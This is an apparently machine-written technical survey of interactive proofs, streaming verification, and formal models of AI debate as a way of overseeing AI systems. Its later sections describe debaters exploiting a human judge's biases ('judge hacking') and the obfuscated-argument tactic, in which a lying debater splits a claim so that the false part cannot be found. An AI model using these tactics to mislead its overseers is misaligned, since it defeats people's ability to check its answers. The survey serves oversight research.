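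Condon and colleagues ask how long the first player can prolong the marker game when each arrow may be used only once. They turn a formula with n variables into a graph where the players first set the variables by choosing paths. The first player then moves to a clause it claims is true. If the second player does not object, the marker follows a detour of n² arrows and comes back for another clause. Objecting to a false clause ends the game quickly, but objecting to a true one sends the marker down a line of n⁴ dots, so the second player objects only to false clauses. With 100 variables, each true clause adds about 10,000 moves, so a good estimate of the game's length gives a good estimate of the number of true clauses. A stronger version of the argument shows that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the length even within a factor of n^ε, for some fixed ε above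 0.

In another model, a speaker addresses many voters, each modelled as a machine with constant memory that hears the speech once. Finding the largest number of voters that a single speech can win over is also PSPACE-hard, even to within a factor of n^ε.

Drucker's shorter transcripts strengthen such results. If solving formulas of length n exactly takes time T(n), his construction implies that close estimates take time at least T(n divided by a power of log n). By his estimate, the 1995 construction made the formulas at least cubically longer, so it gave a much weaker bound.

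### A debater who only flips coins

In their paper on random debaters, Condon and colleagues replace the refuter with an opponent who writes random bits. Verifiers that flip O(log n) coins and read a fixed number of bits from each side still decide exactly the languages in PSPACE.

The proof starts from the sum-check protocol, which uses random numbers from the opponent to reduce the prover's claim step by step to one that the verifier can check on its own. If a dishonest prover needs to break the rules in only one of 1,000 steps, a verifier that reads one random step will almost certainly miss the violation.

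The remedy is to make the prover repeat all its earlier claims in each round and to play about twice as many rounds as the protocol has steps. Each round tests the old claims again with a new random number. A dishonest prover has to break the rules in more than half of the rounds, because otherwise a false claim almost certainly survives to the end, where the verifier finds it.

The verifier also needs the opponent's random numbers but cannot read them in full. The prover copies them into its last message, and the verifier compares one randomly chosen bit of a copy with the original. Overall, the verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/6, so running the whole check four times brings the chance of accepting one below 1/2.

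The hardness results carry over to games against chance. Estimating the expected number of true clauses when a coin sets every second variable is PSPACE-hard within some constant factor. For the marker game against an opponent who moves at random, Condon and colleagues link many copies of one graph in a chain that ends in a very long tail. If the formula is true, the player always reaches the tail. If it is false, the player's chance of reaching the tail shrinks with each copy. For example, if the player gets through each copy with probability at most 0.9, the probability of getting through 100 copies is below 1 in 37,000. Since the tail is much longer than the rest of the graph, the expected length of the game depends mainly on the chance of reaching it, and so can be used to tell whether the formula is true.

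### Counting the bits that a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the human judge's work in a debate by the number of bits read. It defines the debate query complexity of a function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read to get f(x) right in every debate where the truthful side plays well. The verifier flips no coins and may choose each bit after seeing the earlier ones. Unlike in the 1995 model, bits of the input count as well as bits of the transcript. The length of the transcript does not count.

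Suppose that a circuit of two-input gates computes f. Alice argues that the output is 0 and Bob that it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. He picks one whose value does not follow from the values of its two inputs or, if Alice has written 1 for the output gate, he picks that.
3. The verifier reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. It decides for Bob if the value is wrong for that kind of gate, or if the gate is the output and its value is 1. Otherwise it decides for Alice.

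If the true output is 0, Alice writes the true values and Bob has no false value to point to. If the true output is 1 but Alice writes 0, Bob points to the earliest false value in the circuit, so the values that feed into it are all true.

In the six-gate circuit from the section on referees without coins, the true values are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Alice might write 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Bob points to gate 3, which should be the opposite of gate 1. The verifier reads 0 for both gates and decides for Bob.

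Naming one gate among s takes log₂ s bits, and the check takes three more, so DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3. For a circuit with a trillion gates, Bob's choice takes 40 bits, and the verifier reads 43 bits in all. The earlier debate about circuits, in which the players walk from the output back to an input, costs one bit for each level of the circuit and one for the input. If the trillion gates form 1,000 levels, the two debates compare as follows:

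| Debate | Bits the debaters write | Bits the verifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| Walking back from the output | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Writing every gate and pointing to one | about a trillion | 43 |

### All of PSPACE with logarithmically many bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same trick to the verifier itself. Suppose a polynomial-time verifier would normally read a whole debate. The debaters hold that debate, and then Alice writes out the verifier's computation on it, gate by gate. Bob points to a gate with an error, and a new verifier checks only that gate. If the original verifier's computation takes m gates, the new one reads log₂ m + 3 bits.

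Checking a formula with a million variables and ten million clauses takes two gates per clause and about ten million more to combine the results, or about 30 million in all. A verifier that knows the formula can therefore decide who won the game by reading 28 bits.

Since polynomial-time verifiers of debates decide all of PSPACE, a verifier can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading O(log n) bits of a debate. The problems decidable with O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, where a polynomial-space machine also gets an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The class includes advice because the definition of debate query complexity (DQC) allows a different verifier for each input length.

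The converse holds because a verifier that reads few bits can reach only a limited number of places in the debate. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so if it reads 20 bits, at most 2²⁰ − 1 places, about a million, are ever within its reach. The debaters can skip every round that contains none of these places. If the truthful debater's later moves would depend on a skipped round, it can imagine some move by its opponent there and continue as if that move had happened. The shortened debate has polynomial length, and the verifier fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice.

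The same count shows that if f depends on all n input bits, the verifier must read more than log₂ n bits, because it must be able to reach each input bit. For the parity of a million bits, it must read at least 20. A circuit of 999,999 gates computes this parity, so 23 bits are enough.

For a million-bit input, the judge needs at least about 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 are enough, whatever the complexity of the problem, but their method needs 63 bits if the verifier's computation takes n³ gates, where n is the length of the input. That is still very few for an input of this size.

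Coins help a verifier very little when it reads only a few bits. The proof takes two inputs that differ in one bit and have different answers. If Alice plays as she would on one input and Bob as he would on the other, the transcript fits both, and only the differing input bit tells them apart. There is such a pair for every bit of the input. For any outcome of its coins, a verifier that reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach less than an eighth of the input bits, so it errs on some input with probability above 1/3. This is consistent with the 1995 theorem, which doesn't count bits read from the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that, for a million-bit input and a million rounds, a verifier without coins needs to read fewer than 32 more bits than one with coins.

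### The barrier to stronger lower bounds

Most functions of 100 input bits require the verifier to read more than 90 bits, because there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ such functions and far fewer verifiers that read 90 bits. For functions in NP, the verifier needs to read at most some multiple of log n bits, and the question is how large that multiple can be.

Proving even a modest lower bound on this cost would be a breakthrough. A function computed by a circuit with s gates costs at most log₂ s + 3 bits, so if a function in NP costs at least log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it needs at least 8n gates. Nobody has proved a circuit lower bound that large for any function in NP, although theorists expect that some need more gates than any polynomial.

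The known lower bounds depend on which gates the circuit may use. According to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), the record in February 2026 was about 5n for AND, OR and NOT gates and 3.1n if every two-input gate is allowed. By October, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reported 3.5n for circuits with every two-input gate, from a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam. In November, *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cited a bound of about 4n. The pointing debate works with every two-input gate, so a lower bound on DQC only slightly above log₂ n + 5 would improve on the 4n bound.

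The proof that VP ≠ VNP does not remove the barrier. As Computational Complexity explains, it shows that one polynomial, the permanent of an n × n matrix, needs circuits of size 2 to the power Ω((log n)^(4/3)). Those circuits add and multiply numbers, and the bound does not apply to circuits of logic gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this obstacle as an opportunity too, because DQC counts only the bits the judge reads. A lower bound on it would therefore be an argument about information, which might be easier to find than a direct argument about circuits. But every function in P may have a DQC below log₂ n + 6, in which case no such bound exists.

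### What a small number of bits leaves out

In the debate about a circuit with a trillion gates, Alice writes 125 gigabytes. To find the error, Bob has to read all of it or evaluate the circuit himself. This may be acceptable for problems in P, since the debaters only have to do the computation the question requires. For PSPACE-complete problems, the truthful debater also has to play the underlying game perfectly, which may take exponential time, so debaters with limited computing power need other protocols.

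Alice also has to finish her text before Bob points to a place in it, because otherwise she would put her error somewhere else. The verifier then has to be able to go back to any place in the text, which a log-space verifier that reads it once cannot do. Someone other than Alice has to keep the text so that she cannot change it. In the six-gate example, if Alice could answer the verifier's questions after hearing Bob's choice, she would say that gate 3 is 1, which fits gate 1, and win.

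The verifier must know how the circuit is wired, and this knowledge does not count against its limits. To check gate number 618,033,988,749, it has to know the gate's type and which two gates feed it. This may be easy to work out for a regular circuit, but a person could hardly do it for an irregular one.

In the 1995 model, the verifier reads even less of the debate but does more computation. It reads the whole input and may need polynomial time to choose which bits of the transcript to look at. These bits are symbols of an encoded proof, such as the parity of some subset of a move's bits. Unlike a candidate's sound bites, they mean nothing until the verifier compares them with one another. A person who read ten of them would have only the result of a calculation to go on in judging who was right.

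When a judge reads so few bits, misreading one can also change the verdict. If a judge misreads each bit with probability 1%, the chance of at least one mistake in 43 bits is about 35%. A mistake in Bob's pointer sends the judge to another gate, where Alice's values will probably be consistent, so she wins a debate she should have lost. Reading everything several times would fix random mistakes with little extra work, but a judge who is systematically wrong about some kind of step would make the same mistake each time.

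The assumption that fits people least well is that the debaters know the verifier's program. For the verifier to read only a few dozen bits of a debate, Alice has to write out every step of the verifier's computation, and Bob has to be able to show that one step is wrong. With a human judge, Alice would have to write out how that person would weigh the arguments, in steps small enough for the person to confirm any one of them at a glance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings the debaters cannot see, such as large language models, among their open problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) instead treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question at a time, and counts how many questions a debate has to ask it.

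## Verifiers of data streams: protocols and measured prototypes

Most of the verifiers described so far could reread the input as often as they liked, even if they heard the players' messages only once. A verifier of a data stream sees the input only once too. For example, a retailer might send each sale to a cloud service as it happens and keep no copy. Later the retailer asks the service a question about all the sales and has to decide whether the answer is right, since the service may be cheating or have lost some of the data.

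Answering even a simple question can take a lot of memory. Suppose the retailer wants to square the number of sales of each product and add up the squares. The sum is the number of rows that a database produces when it joins the sales table to itself by product. With n products, a machine that reads the sales once and computes the exact sum needs memory proportional to n, even if it uses randomness. With a prover's help, it needs to store only about √n numbers, or about log n if the two can exchange messages back and forth.

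### Notes in the stream

In *Annotations in Data Streams*, Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2012) let a prover who sees the same stream as the verifier add notes to it. The verifier flips private coins, sends no messages, and at the end either gives an answer or refuses to. If the prover is honest, the verifier must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3. Whatever the notes contain, the verifier may give a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. They measure a protocol by the length of the notes, h bits, and the verifier's memory, v bits.

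It matters whether the prover can see ahead. A prover who knows a whole stream of a million numbers can write the median at the start, and the verifier checks it by counting how many numbers are smaller and how many are larger, which takes two 20-bit counters. If each note can depend only on the numbers that have already arrived, h times v must be at least proportional to the length of the stream.

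When the question comes after the data, a verifier can use less memory if the prover sends longer notes. For example, to look up one bit among a million, the verifier divides the bits into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 and keeps a 13-bit fingerprint of each. When it learns which bit it needs, the prover repeats the block that contains it, and the verifier checks that block's fingerprint against the stored one. This takes about 13,000 bits of memory and 1,000 bits of notes.

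### The sum of squares with notes

Suppose a shop has eight products, numbered 0 to 7, and sells them in the order 4, 1, 6, 4, 2, 1, 4, 6. The table shows how many of each product it sold, with products 0 to 3 in row 0 and products 4 to 7 in row 1. Row 2 has no products. Each entry in row 2 continues the straight line through the two counts above it.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
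|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 6 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

The lines also give a row 3, a row 4 and so on. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 1,009, so there are 1,009 rows. Before the first sale, the verifier secretly picks a row at random, say row 2, and stores only its four numbers, which it can update as sales arrive. Each sale from row 1 adds 2 to the number in its column, and each sale from row 0 subtracts 1.

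After the last sale, the prover writes a polynomial that is supposed to give the sum of the squares in each row X. The correct polynomial is 14X² − 6X + 5. The verifier substitutes X = 2 and gets 49, which matches 36 + 4 + 9 + 0. It then adds the values for rows 0 and 1, which are 5 and 13, to get the answer, 18.

To give a wrong answer, the prover has to send a polynomial that differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree in at most two rows, and the prover does not know which row the verifier picked, so it succeeds with probability at most 2/1,009, or about 0.2%.

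With a million products, the table has 1,000 rows of counts and 1,000 columns. A polynomial of degree at most 999 replaces the straight line in each column. The verifier keeps 1,000 numbers, and the prover's note contains 1,999. If the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, the verifier accepts a false note with probability below 10⁻¹⁵. A table with 100 rows would shorten the note to 199 numbers but require the verifier to keep 10,000.

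Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that no protocol can do much better. To compute the sum of squares exactly, h times v must be at least proportional to n, even if the prover can see ahead. The proof is simplest when all the notes come after the stream. A verifier without a prover could then run 20h copies of the protocol side by side, each with its own coins. At the end it would try all 2^h possible notes on every copy and give whatever answer some note gets from most of the copies. Each copy gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3, so it is very unlikely that any note gets the same wrong answer from most of them. This verifier needs about 20hv bits of memory, and without a prover the problem needs memory proportional to n.

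A similar trade-off holds for graph problems. *Rounded Potentials Certify Exact Maximum Flow* (2026) gives a protocol for finding the maximum flow between two points of a network. For a network with n points and capacities up to W, the notes and the memory each take O(n log(nW)) bits, although the network can have about n² links. The product of the two sizes must be at least proportional to n², so the protocol is close to the best possible.

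### The sum-check protocol

In the shop example, the verifier keeps the numbers 6, −2, 3 and 0 only to check that their squares add up to 49. It could instead ask the prover to prove this, and keep much less. Cormode, Thaler and Yi developed this idea in *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011). In a streaming interactive proof, the verifier and the prover both watch the stream and then exchange messages. An honest prover must always convince the verifier, and the verifier may accept a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3.

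The protocol for the sum of squares is a version of the sum-check protocol. The verifier writes each product number in binary, so that product 4 is 100 and product 6 is 110. Before the first sale, it picks a secret point with one random coordinate for each of the three digits, say (2, 4, 3). Each product's weight comes from multiplying three factors, one per digit. A digit 1 contributes its coordinate, and a digit 0 contributes 1 minus its coordinate. The weight of product 4 is 2 × (1 − 4) × (1 − 3) = 12.

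| Product | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| Weight | −6 | 9 | 8 | −12 | 12 | −18 | −16 | 24 |

The verifier adds up the weights of the sales as they go by. The running total is 12, 21, 5, 17, 25, 34, 46 and finally 30, which is the fingerprint of the stream. The verifier stores only the three coordinates and the running total, and computes each weight when needed. If a customer returns a product, the verifier subtracts its weight.

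The prover now claims that the sum of squares is 18, and they go through three rounds:

| Round | Numbers the prover works with | Polynomial the prover sends | Check: values at 0 and 1 | Verifier's coordinate | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 2, 1, 0, 3, 0, 2, 0 | 14X² − 6X + 5 | 5 + 13 = 18 | 2 | 49 |
| 2 | 6, −2, 3, 0 | 13X² − 44X + 40 | 40 + 9 = 49 | 4 | 72 |
| 3 | −6, 6 | 144X² − 144X + 36 | 36 + 36 = 72 | 3 | 900 |

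The first round is the same as in the protocol with notes. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed 18. It then reveals its first coordinate, 2, and the prover must defend the claim that the squares in row 2 add up to 49. In the second round, the prover pairs the numbers in the first half of row 2 with those in the second half, 6 with 3 and −2 with 0, and draws a straight line through each pair. The prover's polynomial gives the sum of the squares of these lines. At coordinate 4, the lines have the values −6 and 6, and the third round treats these in the same way.

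The verifier never has to reveal its last coordinate. It puts X = 3 into the last polynomial and gets 900. The fingerprint is 30, and 30² is 900, so it accepts 18.

If the prover claims 20 instead, the true polynomial fails the first check, so the prover has to send a false one. The two polynomials agree at no more than two of the 1,009 coordinates. Unless the verifier's random coordinate is one of these, the next claim is also false, and the prover has the same problem in the next round. Over three rounds, the chance that the prover ever reaches a true claim is at most 6/1,009, or about 0.6%. If it never does, its last claim disagrees with the fingerprint.

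The prover must not know a coordinate before it sends the polynomial for that round. If it knew that the first coordinate was 2, it could claim a total of 20 and send 12X² − 2X + 5. This polynomial equals 5 at 0 and 15 at 1, which add up to 20, and it has the true value, 49, at 2. The prover could then answer the other rounds honestly, and the verifier would accept the wrong total.

A million products take 20 rounds. The prover sends three numbers in each round, 60 in total. The verifier stores its 20 coordinates, the fingerprint and a few numbers for the current round, which takes about 1,500 bits with 61-bit numbers. The protocol with notes needs memory for 1,000 numbers and a note of 1,999 numbers. The honest prover does little extra work, because the list of numbers it works with halves after every round.

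The verifier of Goldwasser and colleagues needs only this kind of fingerprint of its input, so it can also work on a stream. Every problem in NC, the class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve, therefore has a streaming interactive proof whose memory and communication grow only as a power of log n.

### What hidden randomness adds

In the sum-check protocol, the verifier's messages are random numbers that it chose before the stream began. Klauck and Prakash proved that if such a verifier and the prover each send only one message, looking up one entry among n requires memory and communication that together grow at least as fast as √n.

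*Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2015) showed that a verifier can avoid this bound if its message also depends on the question. Suppose the shop wants to know how many units of product 6 it sold. The verifier has the secret point (2, 4, 3) and the fingerprint 30, as before. It treats the digits of product 6 as another point, (1, 1, 0), and sends the prover a description of the line through the two points.

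The counts define a polynomial in three variables. Its value at a product's digits is that product's count, and its value at the secret point is the fingerprint. The prover has to send the polynomial's values along the line. With t = 0 at product 6 and t = 1 at the secret point, the correct values are 36t³ − 8t + 2. At t = 1 this is 30, which matches the fingerprint, so the verifier accepts 2, the value at t = 0, as the count for product 6.

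The verifier describes the line by its first two points in dictionary order, so the prover cannot tell which of the other 1,008 points on the line is the secret one. A false polynomial of degree 3 agrees with the true one at at most three points, so the verifier misses it with probability at most 3/1,008.

To look up one bit among a million, the verifier can work modulo 101. It stores 147 bits, sends 280 and receives 147, and a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/5. By Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion, a verifier with polynomial time and enough memory can do as well with public coins as with private ones. But in streaming protocols with only a few messages, hiding the coins can exponentially reduce the memory and communication needed.

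With a third message, verifiers can also find medians and nearest neighbours using memory and communication that grow only as a power of log n. To find the stored point closest to a given one, the prover names a point, and the verifier uses one look-up to check that it was in the stream and another to check that the stream had no closer point.

Chakrabarti and colleagues found no such shortcut for the sum of squares. If the verifier's messages depend only on its coins and the question, their method with three messages has a cost of at least about n^(1/3). Whether verifiers whose messages depend on the whole stream can do better remained open.

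Each question also uses up a secret point. Two lines through the same secret point cross only there, so a second question using that point would reveal it. The verifier therefore keeps a separate point and fingerprint for each question it may ask. In the protocol with notes, the verifier can use the same secret row many times, provided the prover doesn't learn which notes the verifier rejected.

### Measured speeds

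Cormode, Thaler and Yi tested their protocols on one core of a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, using random data and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. With this prime, a cheating prover succeeds with probability about 10⁻¹⁶. The sum-check verifier processed about 21 million sales per second while reading the stream, then checked the proof in less than a millisecond. It used at most a kilobyte of memory, even for gigabytes of data. The verifier rejected every proof that the researchers had partly changed or computed from a slightly altered stream.

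For four million products, the prover in the protocol with notes took minutes, while the sum-check prover took 0.2 seconds. Given a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the slower prover has to extend each column by another 1,000 rows, which takes about a billion steps in total if it computes each new number separately.

Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, sped this up with a fast Fourier transform, which extends a whole column at once. They also implemented Goldwasser and colleagues' general protocol for circuits, reducing the prover's time from polynomial in the size of the circuit to little more than linear. The table compares four ways to prove a sum of squares.

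| Protocol | Sales the prover handles per second | Verifier's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, direct calculation | 40,000 for a million products, 10,000 for 17 million | under 1 MB |
| Notes, fast Fourier transform | 350,000 to 750,000 | under 1 MB |
| General protocol for circuits | about 20,000 | under 1 KB |
| Sum-check | 20 to 21 million | under 1 KB |

The verifier handled more than 20 million sales per second in all four. With eight cores, the Fourier method ran more than seven times as fast.

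Counting how many different products were sold is harder, because the prover has to turn every count above 0 into a 1. The circuit does this by raising each count to the power p − 1, where p is the prime, which takes about 61 layers of multiplications. For 131,072 products, the circuit had 16 million gates, the prover needed more than nine minutes, and the conversation took 3,730 rounds. A network delay of 50 milliseconds per round would add about three minutes. Extra kinds of gates cut the number of rounds to 1,310 and the prover's time to a little over seven minutes. A protocol designed for this one question handled 8,000 to 17,000 sales per second, compared with 200 to 300 for the circuit.

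Notes alone worked well for multiplying a matrix by a vector. The matrix was 10,000 by 10,000 and took up 763 megabytes. The verifier used 78 kilobytes of memory, and the prover's note was just the answer, also 78 kilobytes. The prover took 1.6 seconds and the verifier took 4.3 seconds. With only 7.8 kilobytes of memory, the verifier needed a 1.5-megabyte note, which took the prover about a minute to write.

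In these experiments, both parties ran on one machine, so the times do not include network delays. The verifier took about as long as a program with enough fast memory to solve the same problem without a prover. For simple questions, the prover's help therefore saved memory but not time. Cormode and colleagues expected it to save time as well on problems that take much longer to solve than to read.

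### Sum-check for neural networks

Recent implementations use sum-check to prove that a server ran a particular neural network. The verifier usually doesn't read the network's weights, so it has no fingerprint of them. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving how a language model was trained, explains that the protocol then ends with a claim about the prover's data that the verifier cannot check alone. The usual solution is a cryptographic commitment, a short string that the prover publishes in advance to fix its data. The prover can later prove what the data contain at a point the verifier chooses.

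These proofs are still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the zkGPT system took 21.8 seconds on a CPU server to prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. According to *Sable* (2026), earlier systems that use sum-check proved runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. The prover spends much of its time repeatedly halving tables of numbers, as in the shop example. *zkDuel* (2026) compares ways of programming graphics processors to do this.

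Sum-check also needs exact arithmetic, while language models usually round their numbers. The rounded result can depend on the order of the additions and on which other requests the server is processing, and a single changed word can change everything the model writes afterwards. *Sable* therefore requires the server to run an exactly defined integer calculation. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) develops interactive proofs that allow rounding.

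Another way to check a computation is to give it to two servers, as Canetti and colleagues did in a prototype that Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler describe. If the servers disagree on the result, the verifier finds the first step where their computations differ, checks that step itself and sides with the server that did it correctly. This method needs no polynomials or secret points, but at least one of the servers has to be honest.

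## Formal models of AI debate and what they ask of the human judge

AI debate resembles the method with two servers, except that a person settles the disputed step. In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, the two systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

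### The theorem of 2018

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. The proof is short because every problem in PSPACE translates into a game in which two players take turns, and the polynomial-time test that decides the winner serves as the judge.

One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. In each round she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

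| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. A count up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would take 1,000 rounds, and the judge would only have to add and compare numbers, then test one at the end.

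The judge in the theorem is a program that fits the problem. It reads and remembers every statement and never makes a mistake. The debaters know the program and have unlimited computing power. A person brings the same abilities to every question and may already believe the false answer. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. They expect that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters limits what debate can do, and they leave the question of whether people are above that threshold to experiments.

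Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that PSPACE is the right measure. An AI system is a physical computer, so it is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-complete problems, let alone PSPACE-complete ones. Its advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world. They also point out that training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists.

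### Human limits and formal limits

We can replace each of the judge's ideal qualities with a human limit, and each limit roughly corresponds to a type of referee from earlier sections. All the judges in this table run in polynomial time.

| The judge | Nearest formal limit | Problems it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| forgets, but can look back | logarithmic memory, rereading | PSPACE |
| hears everything once, but remembers it | polynomial memory, one-way reading | PSPACE |
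| forgets and hears everything once | logarithmic memory, one-way reading, no coins | P |
| forgets and hears once, but makes hidden random checks | the same, with about log n hidden coins | PSPACE |
| forgets and hears once, and the debaters can foresee the checks | the same, with public coins | P |
| reads only a part | a few symbols, which coins select | PSPACE |
| errs at random | bounded error | PSPACE |

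In theory, forgetting does no harm if the judge has a transcript. Irving and colleagues also consider a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements in a debate of 100. They note that this judge can still decide all of PSPACE if a statement may have polynomial length, because the debaters can repeat the whole position each time. In a debate about Go, every statement could show the full board with one more move, and the judge would compare neighbouring boards and count the score at the end. But if each statement is a single sentence, three of them contain only a few facts, and the judge is close to a log-space referee who hears the debate once.

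Debate query complexity is a poor model of a human judge who reads only part of a debate. The few bits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count come from a record of the judge's own reasoning, which nobody could write out for a person.

Random errors are easier to deal with because a majority vote among independent judges reduces them. Debate also helps by having the judge check only the disputed step. A judge with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each step has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake over 100 steps, but only a 1% chance on a single step. A verifier's errors come from fresh coin flips, but people often make the same mistakes as one another. Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. They suggest majority votes, training judges, and giving more weight to people who have shown that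 they judge well. If people judge some kinds of question badly, it may be enough to know which ones.

A predictable judge is the most worrying case. A person can roll a die to decide which statement to check, so the debaters cannot foresee the choice. But debaters can still learn the person's biases from thousands of earlier verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports a trial with human and AI judges, calls exploiting a judge's beliefs and biases "judge hacking". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that training with debate will lead to judge hacking by default, at least with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

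A single wrong verdict can also lead to several mistakes during training. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who propose an answer in each round, argue about it and learn only the judge's verdict. For any constant d above 1, they construct cases in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong in k rounds. With d = 10 and 1,000 wrong verdicts, every learner makes on the order of 10,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the supposedly right answer after each round, it would make about 1,000 mistakes plus a much smaller number on a comparable problem.

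The formal classes also describe how a judge's needs grow with the length of the question, so they don't determine what a judge needs for a single debate of 100 statements. A log-space judge may use 2 log₂ n bits or 2,000 log₂ n bits. For a question of a million symbols, that is about 40 bits or 40,000, and a person could keep only the 40 in mind. Constant memory resembles a person's working memory in that neither grows with the question, but a person also has decades of knowledge, which a machine would have to store in its program. A constant-memory machine could in principle have the answers to all questions up to some fixed length built in. The table therefore cannot show which questions a particular person could judge, and is more useful as a guide to how debaters can cheat a limited judge and which formats stop them.

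### Doubly-efficient debate

Another group of models treats human judgement as an oracle, or black box, and counts the questions put to people, without modelling the judge's memory. The sum-check protocol cannot handle such an oracle, because it has to translate the whole computation into polynomials, and nobody can write human judgement out as a program. The theorem that one prover can prove everything in PSPACE is false when the computation includes an oracle. Two competing debaters avoid the problem, because the judge needs to look only at the step they disagree about.

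Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Some steps need judgement, such as leaving out studies with clear flaws. As in the pointing debate about circuits, Alice writes out every step of the review and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. If that step needs judgement, one person answers one question about it. The number of human answers stays the same whether the review has 100 steps or 100 million.

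The honest debater's work is also limited to about T log T steps for a task that takes T steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might need exponential time.

People do not always agree on whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random, a case that Irving and colleagues had left open. Alice states a probability, say 3/4, that a person would see a flaw. The debaters then settle the step by drawing a random number together, each contributing a part that the other cannot predict. If Alice could choose the outcomes herself, she could report that a fair coin landed heads 100 times in a row. Each result would be plausible on its own, but the whole sequence has a probability of about one in 10³⁰.

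If Bob objects to a probability, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with Alice's figure. The number of answers needed grows with K², where K measures how much small shifts in human opinion can change the final result. For example, if no answer's probability shifts by more than 0.1%, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K × 0.1%. The length of the task does not determine K, but K can be as large as the number of steps, T. The method saves human effort only if K is well below √T.

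Even when K is 1, the constants in the paper's protocol require about 20 million human answers to settle one objection. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The judge has to detect errors of one part in 600. When opinion is evenly divided, estimating it that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 350,000 answers with any simple sampling method. A constant number of answers can therefore be far too many for any real panel of judges.

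Alice also has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 smaller steps. The full record then has a million steps. If each of those also takes 1,000 steps to explain, the record has a billion.

### Obfuscated arguments

In recursive debate, Alice divides her claim into a few sub-claims, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice divides that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left. The debaters explore only one path through the argument, as in the example with primes, so they don't have to write everything down. But Bob has to know which sub-claim is false.

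Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a liar can exploit this, after the problem had come up in experiments. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that she is wrong without finding a factor. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up in a range without a factor. The final question might be whether a particular number divides x. The judge correctly answers no, and Alice wins.

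In this debate the judge makes no errors and has very little to remember. The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor x.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. In later rounds, she earns rewards if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his old ones. In the last round, a human judgement replaces his estimates.

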